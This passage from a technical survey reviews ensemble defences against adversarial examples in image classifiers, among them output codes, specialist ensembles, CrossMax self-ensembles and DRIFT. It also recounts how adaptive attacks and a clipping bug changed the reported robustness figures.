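The two cosine terms are meant to break what the paper calls gradient consensus, the tendency of different transformations to yield similar gradients. If all the filters give similar gradients, expectation over transformation (averaging over a defence's randomness) quickly finds a perturbation that defeats them together. Guesmi and Shafique claim to prove that the chance of a perturbation transferring from one filter to another is at most proportional to the squared cosine between their gradients. Their proof sketch does not quite support this, because it expands the loss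 to first order, which gives an effect proportional to the cosine itself. For a cosine of 0.3, the square is only 0.09. The result also covers only perturbations made against a single filter, which is the same gap as in the bound for TRS.

On ImageNet photographs, DRIFT kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, with 84.66% on clean images. DiffPure, the best-known rival in the comparison, uses a diffusion model to clean up the image first and kept 67.01%. But the attacker in these tests knew the classifier and was unaware of the filters. The attack therefore targeted the bare classifier, much like the PGD examples used to train the filters, so 74.30% measures protection against transferred examples, not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

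Guesmi and Shafique also claim a lead under adaptive attacks that use BPDA and expectation over transformation. These are sensible tests for a randomised defence, but they may not be the hardest ones here. DRIFT's stated goal is to give an attacker who combines the gradients a noisy and incoherent signal. Yu's group found the same condition in the older ensembles, where it slowed attacks without removing the adversarial examples. DRIFT has only four filters, so an attacker can compute all four gradients exactly, without random sampling, and reweight them as MORA does. The linear calculation suggests that four orthogonal members would at most double the L2 distance to the boundary. A reweighting attack would test whether DRIFT gains more than that.

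### Counting the attacks that a pool of models needs

All of these methods try to create diversity through the training loss. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how diverse models are without such training. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of perturbed versions of an image that together fool a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If four perturbed images are enough to fool 17 of 20 models, and three are not, the value at 85% coverage is 4/20 = 0.2. If one perturbed image fools all 20, the value is 1/20 = 0.05.

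Computing the exact minimum is intractable, so the study uses a greedy search. It attacks all models jointly, removes those that the attack fools, and repeats on the rest. The result is an upper bound, and even with a perfect joint attack, it is only guaranteed to be within a factor of $1+\ln 17\approx3.8$ of the true minimum for 17 models.

They built three pools of MNIST classifiers. The first used one architecture and one training recipe and varied only the random starting weights. The second also varied the training data, augmentation and optimisation, and the third mixed fully connected and convolutional networks as well. The mixed pool had clearly higher systemic robustness at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and kept its advantage at larger budgets. Changing only the starting weights, the easiest way to build an ensemble, therefore produces models with largely the same weaknesses.

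But part of the difference may have another cause. The measure equals 1 whenever the attack cannot reach the required coverage, so a pool whose models are individually harder to attack also scores higher. Mixed architectures may also make the joint attack harder to optimise, as they did for the attacks on ensembles, and a weaker attack raises the estimate. The scores also leave out one advantage of an averaging ensemble, which is that its attacker has to find a single image that works rather than a different one for each member.

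In a second experiment, 20 students from the most diverse MNIST pool trained further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual students hardly changed. The study found the same tendency in language models. After eight models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to compromise all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1. A defender who trains ensemble members on labels from one teacher, perhaps to save labelling costs, can therefore lose diversity even if the members' individual robustness scores hardly change.

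## Ensembles that split the classes among their members

In the ensembles described so far, every member has the same ten-class task, so training has to make the members differ. A defender can instead give each member a different, simpler task. One network might only classify photographs as animals or vehicles, while another divides the ten classes in a different way. Defenders hope that members with different tasks will learn different features.

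### Error-correcting output codes

Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri developed this idea in the early 1990s, borrowing from the codes that protect digital messages against noise. Each class gets a codeword, a string of $N$ bits, and a separate binary classifier predicts each bit. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword has the smallest Hamming distance from the $N$ predicted bits, meaning that it differs from them in the fewest places.

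| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of these codewords differ in at least three bits. If the image belongs to class B and member 1 gets its bit wrong, the answers are 11011, which is one bit from B and at least two from every other codeword, so the ensemble still chooses B. A code with minimum distance $d$ always corrects $\lfloor (d-1)/2\rfloor$ wrong bits, so this one corrects one. If members 1 and 3 both get their bits wrong, the answers are 11111, which is one bit from D and two from B, so the ensemble chooses D. Of the ten possible pairs of errors on an image of class B, six produce the wrong class and four produce a tie.

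If each member errs independently on 5% of images, two or more of the five fail on 2.3% of images. A 16-bit code with minimum distance 8 corrects three errors, and under the same assumptions four or more of its members fail on only 0.7% of images. But if the members all fail on the same images, the ensemble is wrong on 5% of images, regardless of the code's length.

An attacker looks for those shared failures. In the table, members 1 and 3 both separate A and B from C and D, so one perturbation will probably flip both. Giving every member a different split requires a longer code. Four classes can be split in only seven ways, and a code that doesn't repeat a split needs six of them to reach a minimum distance of 3. Members with different splits can still fail together, because a change that makes an image of class B resemble class D pushes every member that separates B from D towards the wrong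 bit. Flipping all of those bits turns B's codeword into D's.

In the linear picture, the gain is also limited when the members are as different as possible. Flipping four orthogonal members, each with margin $m$, takes an L2 change of $m\sqrt4 = 2m$. A 16-bit code that corrects three errors can fail after four flips, so fooling it takes at most twice the change needed to flip one bit.

### A claim of 57% and what an attack left of it

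Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), used these codes as a defence against adversarial examples. They chose Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. With ten classes and 16 bits, no code has a larger minimum distance than the 8 that this gives. They wrote the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, squashed each output $z_j$ into the same range with the tanh function, and computed the probability of class $k$ from the match with its codeword $C_k$:

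$$p_k=\frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_i\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)}.$$

A single output, however extreme, can lower a perfect match score only from 16 to 14, whereas one very large logit can decide the class under softmax. Verma and Swami argued that an attacker must therefore move several outputs together, which should take a larger change to the image.

They knew the analogy with noisy messages was imperfect. Adversarial perturbations are not random, and they noted that errors in different bits tend to occur together, which reduces the effective distance between codewords. They tried to limit this by training four separate networks, each producing a quarter of the bits. Without adversarial training, their best CIFAR-10 ensemble reportedly kept 57.4% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

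Tramèr and colleagues doubted the evaluation because the paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Verma and Swami had cited the curve containing that result as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

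The discrepancy came from the code that combined the members. It applied a sigmoid to each output, then a logarithm, then softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss added another logarithm. These steps were numerically unstable together, and the gradients were of little use. When Tramèr's group removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked with a hinge loss (which rises in a straight line rather than flattening out), accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted a success at any step of the attack.

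Song, Kang and Tay trained all the binary classifiers together in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) and claimed up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's ensemble. They tested it with standard attacks, which had made the earlier ensemble look much more robust than it was.

### One network for each bit

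The four networks in Verma and Swami's ensemble still computed several bits from shared features. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested how much this sharing mattered. They generated random codes with a large minimum distance and rejected those in which two members divided the classes in nearly the same way. Their attacks included 200-step PGD with two losses, versions that removed the tanh, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the L2 size of the change together with a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, under the most successful attack for each norm.

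| Bits | Bits per network | Errors corrected | Clean | L-infinity, 0.031 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 88.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | 87.5 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 85.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| 32 | 1 | 7 | 86.6 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 1 | 15 | 87.5 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

Separate networks account for nearly all the robustness of the 16-bit ensemble. Size alone does not explain the result, because an ordinary ensemble of 16 full networks, each answering the ten-class question, had almost no accuracy left under attack. (The training loss and schedule also differed, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

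Longer codes did not help, although in theory they correct far more errors. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the difficulty of keeping the members' questions distinct in a long code. In their 64-bit code, two members' questions could differ on only one class. They also counted the wrong bits in the ensemble's output for attacked images. When networks shared features, the most common count equalled the code's minimum distance, the smallest number of bits separating two classes' codewords, so the perturbation had typically replaced one class's codeword with another's. With separate networks the counts were lower, and many were close to the smallest number of wrong bits that changes the predicted class.

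The 26.4% is still an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower. These attacks were untargeted, and targeting each wrong class in turn helped reduce the earlier ensemble's figure from under 20% to under 5%.

Adversarial training raised the figure further, by an amount that depended on how the examples were generated. An attack on the whole 16-bit ensemble can stop once it has flipped four bits, so the other members may train on perturbations that do not challenge them. Philippon and Gagné instead ran PGD separately against each binary classifier. With two steps per attack, accuracy was 41.6% under PGD and 80.7% on clean images. With five steps, it was 44.2% and 75.2%. Training on attacks against the whole ensemble gave no more than 36.4% under PGD. All of these PGD results are below the 56.36% that Li and colleagues got from ordinary adversarial training of an ensemble, though they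 used a different kind of network and a shorter PGD attack.

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns the codewords from the data instead of generating them at random. Its training loss pushes different classes' codewords apart and lowers the correlation between bits. On CIFAR-10, one version kept 40.77% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method but only 3.21% under PGD. The best version kept 14.51% under PGD. Chou and Chen report no adaptive attack and no perturbation budget, so these results are hard to compare with others.

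### Specialists that reject what they disagree about

Output codes are meant to recover the right class from partly wrong outputs. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, instead aimed to build an ensemble that detects adversarial examples and declines to classify them. They observed that adversarial examples made from one class are usually misclassified as one of a few other classes. For each class, they listed the wrong classes that accounted for 80% of these confusions, then trained one specialist network to distinguish the listed classes and another to handle the remaining classes. With ten classes, this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on every class brings the total to 21 networks.

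Each class is in the training set of exactly 11 of the 21 networks. If all 11 networks trained on a class vote for it, the ensemble averages their predictions and answers with high confidence. Otherwise, it averages all 21. In that case, for any class, at least one of the 11 networks trained on it prefers another class and gives it a probability below 0.5, while the ten networks that never trained on it should give it almost none. The average for any class can hardly exceed $(10+0.5)/21=0.5$, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 rejects the image.

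On MNIST, the ensemble assigned low confidence to most of the adversarial examples it misclassified. But Abbasi and Gagné generated all the adversarial examples against a different network, so the test measured only protection against transferred examples.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the ensemble directly. For a chosen wrong class $y^*$, they minimised

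$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j:\,y^*\in U_j}J\big(F_j(x'),\,y^*\big),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $F_j$ handles, $J$ is a penalty for not answering $y^*$, and $c$ sets the balance. The sum contains just the 11 networks whose agreement the attacker needs. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, with all 11 networks voting for the wrong class, so the ensemble accepted each image at the highest possible confidence. The average L2 change was 2.50, which is 81.2% more than a single network required. Eleven orthogonal linear members would have required 3.3 times as much as one member, so the specialists' different questions left them with much in common. When the target was a class that people attacking the original digit commonly reach, the average change was only 1.86.

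*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper on the same idea, reports that direct attacks on specialists succeed considerably less often than attacks on a single network or an ordinary ensemble. He et al.'s results are compatible with this, since attacks that need larger changes succeed less often when the size of the change is capped.

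He and colleagues also tested combinations of defences that were not designed together. They took three published detectors of adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors raised the average L2 change from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still imperceptible. Examples made against one detector often fooled another, in one case 96% of the time. Feature squeezing did no better. It compares a network's predictions on an image with those on a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer grey levels. On MNIST, fooling this combination required only 23.3% more change than fooling the reduction in grey levels alone.

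### The fractal ensemble

Codes and specialists both depend on the attack failing to fool some members. *An Ensemble Approach Towards Adversarial Robustness* (Qian, 2021) instead limits how much an attack can change each member's output. Its members are L2-nonexpansive networks, which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so an L2 change of 2 in the image changes a member's score by at most 2. A single network of this kind is somewhat less accurate, at 98.2% on clean MNIST digits, so Qian divided the problem into easier ones.

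The MNIST ensemble starts with a subtask for each of the 45 pairs of digits. For the four hardest pairs (3 and 5, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, 7 and 9), Qian replaced the single network with a "fractal" group. A group of 12 for telling 4s from 9s could work as follows:

1. Members 1 to 4 divide part of the 4s among themselves. Each learns to separate its own 4s from all the 9s.
2. Members 5 to 8 all use the remaining 4s and divide part of the 9s among themselves.
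3. Members 9 to 12 use the 4s and 9s that are still uncompared. They again divide the 4s, and each sees all of these 9s.

Every pairing of a training 4 with a training 9 appears in exactly one subtask. During training, Qian periodically moved images to the member that classified them most robustly, so each member came to specialise in a certain kind of 4 or 9. The 17 members for this pair classified poorly on their own, with accuracies from 66.8% to 92.9%, but the group reached 99.1%.

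The ensemble then combines evidence in the reverse order. Let $u_i$ be the weight of member $i$'s evidence against "4" and $v_i$ the weight of its evidence against "9". When members trained on different 9s, their evidence against "9" adds up. When they trained on the same 9s, their evidence overlaps, and only the strongest counts. The same rule applies to the 4s, which gives the totals

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{4}u_i+\max\Big(\max_{5\le i\le 8}u_i,\ \sum_{i=9}^{12}u_i\Big),$$

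$$V=\max\Big(\max_{1\le i\le 4}v_i,\ \sum_{i=5}^{8}v_i+\max_{9\le i\le 12}v_i\Big).$$

The group outputs "4" if $U<V$. For the full ten-digit problem, each digit's score is the strongest evidence against it from any pair, and the group outputs the digit with the lowest score.

This arrangement produces what Qian calls a don't-care condition. If the image is a 4 and one first-level member is confident enough of that, the group outputs "4" whatever the other members output. That member compared its 4s with every 9, so its evidence against "9" is complete. Members that get the image wrong have compared it with only some of the 4s, so the ensemble gives their evidence less weight.

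A group with just two first-level members, each trained on half of the 4s, shows the effect. Let $x$ be a member's output between 0 ("9") and 1 ("4"), and let $f$ be the share of the rejected digit's training images that the member saw. With Qian's trust parameter set to 1, the member's belief against the rejected digit is

$$b=\frac{2f\,|x-\tfrac12|}{\tfrac12+f\,|x-\tfrac12|},$$

and its weight of evidence is $-\ln(1-b)$. Suppose the first member outputs 0.95 and the second, fooled by an attack, outputs 0.10. The first has $f=1$, which gives $b=0.947$ and a weight of 2.94 against "9". The second has $f=0.5$, which gives $b=0.571$ and a weight of 0.85 against "4". The group answers "4". Even an output of 0 from the second member would raise its weight only to 1.10.

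An L2 change of 2 can lower the first member's score by at most 2, so a large enough score keeps that member confident under any attack within that limit. Qian proved the condition for first-level members. Similar conditions usually hold for images that depend on the deeper levels, including all the 9s in this arrangement, but they are unproven.

Qian chose the L2 budget of 2 because half the distance to the nearest digit with a different label is more than 2 for 96% of MNIST training images. At a threshold of 2.5, the share falls to 79%, so the average change that He's group needed to fool the specialists was fairly large by this standard.

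At that budget, the full ensemble of 104 networks had 99.0% accuracy on clean digits and 70.0% under the combination of four attacks. The version with one network per pair had only 57.9% under attack, so replacing the four hard pairs with fractal groups helped. But a single network with L2 adversarial training, the standard defence, did almost as well, with 98.7% on clean digits and 69.8% under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, at a budget of 1.5, the fractal ensemble was more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean images (90.0% against 85.2%) but less accurate under attack (54.5% against 62.2%).

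The 70.0% accuracy may also be too high. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack left 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, but starting it from examples made against a smoother copy of the ensemble left 76.5%. This suggests that the confident members' flat outputs hid the gradient. Combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the adversarially trained network. Because the attacks succeed on such different images, a further attack could well fool the ensemble on more of them.

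Qian also reports 36.9% "provable" robustness at the same budget, but this is not certified accuracy in the usual sense because it relies on an unproved assumption. The calculation shifts every member's score in the harmful direction and checks whether the ensemble's answer changes. The networks are guaranteed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which requires a shift of 2, and this proves robustness for only 2.1% of test digits. Qian got 36.9% by assuming that the constant is at most 0.7 near each image, which reduces the shift to 1.4. This assumption is false for at least some images, because the attacks fooled the ensemble on about 0.2% of the digits counted as safe.

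## Ensembles inside one network: many resolutions and many layers

Qian's MNIST ensemble needed 104 networks. A single network can also act as an ensemble if it classifies several altered copies of an image, or if several of its layers each make a prediction. This takes far less memory, but the members share most of their weights, so their errors probably differ less than those of separately trained networks.

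### Noise as a source of members

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, made their members out of random noise. They put a layer that adds Gaussian noise in front of every convolution, so each pass through the network uses fresh noise $\epsilon_j$ and amounts to a slightly different classifier $f_{\epsilon_j}$. The defence averages the probabilities from $n$ passes,

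$$p(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\epsilon_j}(x),$$

and the benefit levels off at about ten passes.

The noise must also be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%. Training with noise minimises the average loss of the noisy classifiers, which is an upper bound on the loss of their average, because $-\log\mathbb E[f]\le\mathbb E[-\log f]$. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it also adds roughly $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ to the ordinary loss, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and so penalises sharp curvature. Liu and colleagues equate this penalty with a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, but that step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

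In their own test on CIFAR-10, the defended network kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at a strength that left an undefended network below 10% and the best earlier defence at 48%. But one stated purpose of the noise at test time is to perturb the gradient and so fool gradient-based attacks. An attacker can undo much of that with expectation over transformation. Any robustness from the smoother loss would survive such an attack. (Smoothing methods add similar noise but derive a proof from it.)

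### Four resolutions in one input

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence with three parts: a stack of noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, class predictions from many layers of the network, and a rule called CrossMax for combining predictions.

The first part imitates human vision. The eye makes constant small involuntary movements, and its resolution drops away from the centre of the gaze, so a person sees a stream of shifted and blurred views where a classifier sees one fixed frame. For CIFAR photographs, the defence shrinks the 32-pixel image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges each copy back to 32 and stacks the copies with the original:

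$$\bar X=\big[\,UD_{32}X,\;UD_{16}X,\;UD_{8}X,\;UD_{4}X\,\big].$$

Here $D_r$ shrinks the image to $r\times r$ pixels and $U$ enlarges it again. With three colours per copy, the network receives 12 channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

Shrinking an image weakens fine-grained perturbations. If the shrinking is done by averaging, each pixel of the smallest copy is the mean of an 8 by 8 block, and changes of $\pm\epsilon$ with random signs alter that mean by only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{64}=\epsilon/8$. But an attacker who shifts all 64 pixels in the same direction changes the mean by the full $\epsilon$. The extra resolutions therefore push the attacker towards coarse patterns without ruling out any attack within the budget.

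The noise hinders an attacker less than its size suggests, because random changes mostly cancel out while the attacker's add up. Its standard deviation is 0.2, over six times the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel. Yet in a linear classifier with 3072 equal weights, a perturbation of 8/255 would still shift the score about nine times as far as the noise does.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet152 (a 152-layer network) already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its first and last layers and fine-tuned it briefly on ordinary CIFAR images, with no adversarial training. Robustness required a small learning rate. Higher rates also gave good clean accuracy but not robustness, and accuracy under attack peaked early in training and then declined.

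### Predictions from every layer

To get more predictions from one network, they froze its weights and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. They then attacked the final prediction of an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet152 at 8/255 and examined the probes' predictions. Accuracy barely changed at most layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last few. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the features halfway through were still mostly dog-like.

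Attacks on layers at other depths also mainly affected nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and a perturbation designed to fool one group seldom fooled the other two. The paper calls this adversarial layer decorrelation and treats the layers as members of a "self-ensemble".

All of these perturbations targeted a single layer, so the experiment measures transfer between layers. An attacker of the whole self-ensemble can optimise against every layer at once, a limitation that also weakened the transfer results for TRS and DRIFT. The paper's test of the layers without the multi-resolution input suggests that they don't add much by themselves. Combined with CrossMax, the layers of an ordinary ResNet152 kept some accuracy up to a budget of 5/255, which is short of 8/255 but higher than the roughly 3/255 for the average of the layers or the last layer alone.

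### CrossMax

CrossMax is meant to stop a confident minority of fooled members from outvoting the rest. It borrows from the Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The rule has three steps:

1. Subtract from each predictor's logits that predictor's largest logit.
2. Subtract from each class's scores the largest score that any predictor now gives that class.
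3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the $k$-th highest score when the predictors are layers of unequal quality.

Take three predictors and three classes, where an attacker has pushed the third predictor to an extreme.

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (5, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 30) |
| After step 1 | (0, −2, −5) | (0, −1, −3) | (−30, −30, 0) |
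| After step 2 | (0, −1, −5) | (0, 0, −3) | (−30, −29, 0) |

The mean of the logits is (3, 2, 10.3), so averaging picks the third class because of one predictor. The median after step 2 is (0, −1, −3), so CrossMax picks the first class.

The plain median of the logits, (4, 3, 1), would have picked the same class, so this example doesn't show what the subtractions are for. In an ablation with ten separate networks at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 4% with no subtraction, 4% with the first alone and 22% with both. It was 0% with the second alone or with the two in reverse order. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the first subtraction as a guard against a predictor that shifts all its logits by a constant. The second is meant to make a class win through consistent support.

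After step 2 no score can exceed 0, and a class that more than half of the predictors rank first has a median of exactly 0. CrossMax with the median therefore never scores another class above the majority's choice, but other classes can tie with it. For example, three predictors that all output (5, 3, 0) produce (0, 0, 0), a three-way tie. With the third-highest score in place of the median, any class that three layers rank first scores 0, the highest possible score, however many layers disagree.

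The consequences for a gradient attack are worse. As long as a majority ranks the correct class first, its score stays at 0 and has no gradient, so the attacker gets a signal only from the wrong classes. Each of those scores depends on at most two predictors, the one that supplies the median and the one that supplies the maximum in step 2. Making the second predictor more favourable to a class can lower the ensemble's score for that class. In the example, raising predictor 2's logit for class 2 from 3 to 3.5 lowers the ensemble's score for class 2 from −1 to −1.5. The rise from 4% to 22% after adding the step that causes this reversal might reflect a better decision rule, but one would also expect it if the gradients had led the attack in the wrong direction.

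The exact choice of $k$ seems to matter little. ETH-DISCO's *self ensembling resnet152*, an independent reimplementation, reports a difference of about 1–2% between using the second-highest and the third-highest score.

### The claims, and the hypothesis behind them

The table gives the published accuracy, in per cent, without adversarial training. The budget is 8/255 and the attack is the version of AutoAttack for randomised models.

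| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench at the time had robust accuracies of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. A few epochs of training on single-step adversarial examples raised the defence's reported robust accuracies to 78.1% and 51.3%. If these figures had been accurate, brief fine-tuning would have matched or beaten years of work on adversarial training.

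The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so the 71.9% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The headline figures are also the higher of two counts. AutoAttack stops counting an image as correct once an attack on it succeeds, and by that count the three self-ensembles kept 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100, which is below the earlier best. The headline figures apparently come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise, which corrects some of the wrong answers. The five-point lead on CIFAR-100 depends on this second count, which is defensible for a randomised classifier because a perturbation that works for only one draw of the noise is not a reliable attack.

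Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. Their evidence was an ablation on CIFAR-100 that replaced the $k$-th highest score with an ordinary mean and dropped both subtractions. Accuracy under attack was still 40.6%, compared with 57.8% for full CrossMax. This is fairly weak evidence, because both versions included random noise and shifts, which can mask gradients without CrossMax.

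They relied more on what the attacks looked like. Their "interpretability-robustness hypothesis" is that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. When they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards "apple", they got a recognisable apple, whereas an ordinary network gives noise. With a very large budget of 128/255, attacks turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain.

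There is a simpler explanation of these pictures. Leaving out the random changes, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the original image as

$$\nabla_X L=\sum_{r}(UD_r)^\top g_r ,$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient with respect to the copy at resolution $r$. For the small copies, the matrix $(UD_r)^\top$ spreads each value over a whole block of pixels. Coarse shapes will therefore appear in the gradient of any network behind this input, whether or not the network is robust. Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. When the attacker wrote the perturbation itself as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and shifts during the attack, ordinary undefended classifiers and CLIP (a network that matches images with text) also yielded recognisable pictures. Those networks are brittle, so attacks that look meaningful can't be a sufficient sign of robustness.

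### A break, a bug and a corrected break

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. Carlini and Tramèr had helped to break thirteen defences in 2020. The first version of the report put the defence's accuracy close to zero because of a bug.

Fort found the bug in early December, when his attempts to reproduce the attack gave inconsistent results. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traces it to the way the attack repeated itself. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly clipped every pixel to within 8/255 of the round's starting image. But each new round started from the perturbed image that the previous one had produced, and clipped around that. After $n$ rounds the total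 change could reach

$$\|x_n-x_0\|_\infty\le n\cdot\tfrac{8}{255},$$

where $x_0$ is the original image. Fort measured 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allow 160/255. From the sixteenth round, the limit was wide enough to turn every photograph into the same flat grey. The remedy is to clip around $x_0$ in every round.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. That same month, Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. Fort published his note in January 2025, and the corrected attack report followed in February.

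The attack still succeeded on most images with the bound enforced. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the defence's released code. Their adaptive attack reduced the models' accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack.

The attack uses a familiar method for each obstacle. It replaces CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers' predictions, so that every layer contributes to the gradient at every step and none pushes it in the wrong direction. This removes most of CrossMax's protection against gradient attacks, because the attacker never differentiates through it. A perturbation that fools this easier model counts only if it also fools the full defence with CrossMax restored. The attack also averages the gradient over many draws of the random noise, shifts and colour changes.

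The report also gives evidence, independent of the new attack, that the original evaluation was too weak. It applies a unit test for attacks, which keeps the defended network but gives it an artificial classification task built so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but the original evaluation's attack passed only 60% of the time. A high score under an attack that fails this test is poor evidence that a defence is strong, though the failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Defenders can run the test themselves before anyone else has thought of a better attack, and in this case it would have caught the problem.

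### What robustness remains

The 11% robust accuracy left on CIFAR-10 is no real achievement, because a classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat" gets 10%. On CIFAR-100 the same strategy gets 1%, so 14% is probably genuine resistance to this attack, though it is only about a third of what the best adversarially trained network achieved at the time. Both the 11% and the 14% are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

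These results come from 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of six or seven points. That is too wide to rank the defence against other weak ones, but the results are still far too low to support figures of 62% or 48%.

Fort raised a more substantial objection, that the attack had targeted a demonstration version of the defence from a public notebook. He ran his own adaptive attack, within the bound, on a self-ensemble built from all 54 layer outputs of the ResNet152. It kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. The two sides' measurements are therefore not far apart. Even Fort's version lost more than half of its claimed accuracy, if its accuracy was as low as he reports. The combination of three self-ensembles, which produced the 72% headline figure, could be somewhat more robust than either version, but the corrected result gives no reason to expect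 it to keep most of its score, since the same substitution and averaging apply to it.

In the note, Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people called the attacked house a road and the attacked sea a mountain, as the model had. He concludes that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see, and that a model whose answer changes in the same way has not made a mistake.

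This is right in principle, but it can explain only a few of the attack's successes. People in Bartoldson's study still classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. If the share is similar here, ambiguous images make up roughly 10% of the test set, but the corrected attack fooled the CIFAR-10 models on almost 90%. Two hand-picked images and a restricted list of answers are not enough to show that ambiguity explains the rest. A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks alongside the unaltered photographs and let them choose from every class.

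The dispute seriously weakens the interpretability-robustness hypothesis. Attacks on the defended models were recognisable and meaningful, which was supposed to indicate robustness, but an attacker who kept to the usual budget could still fool the models on most images.

### Randomised ensembles that mislead AutoAttack

The defence had scored well on the version of the field's standard test meant for randomised models. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) explain how badly that version can fail. They set out to study a denoising network placed in front of a frozen classifier. They trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a tiny learning rate. It learned to pass images through almost unchanged, and clean accuracy stayed the same.

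A ResNet-18 behind such a front end kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but only because the front end masked the gradients. The front end hardly alters the image, so an attacker can leave it out when computing gradients, and this variant of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. Inspecting the design would not have revealed the masking, because the network was fully differentiable and had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

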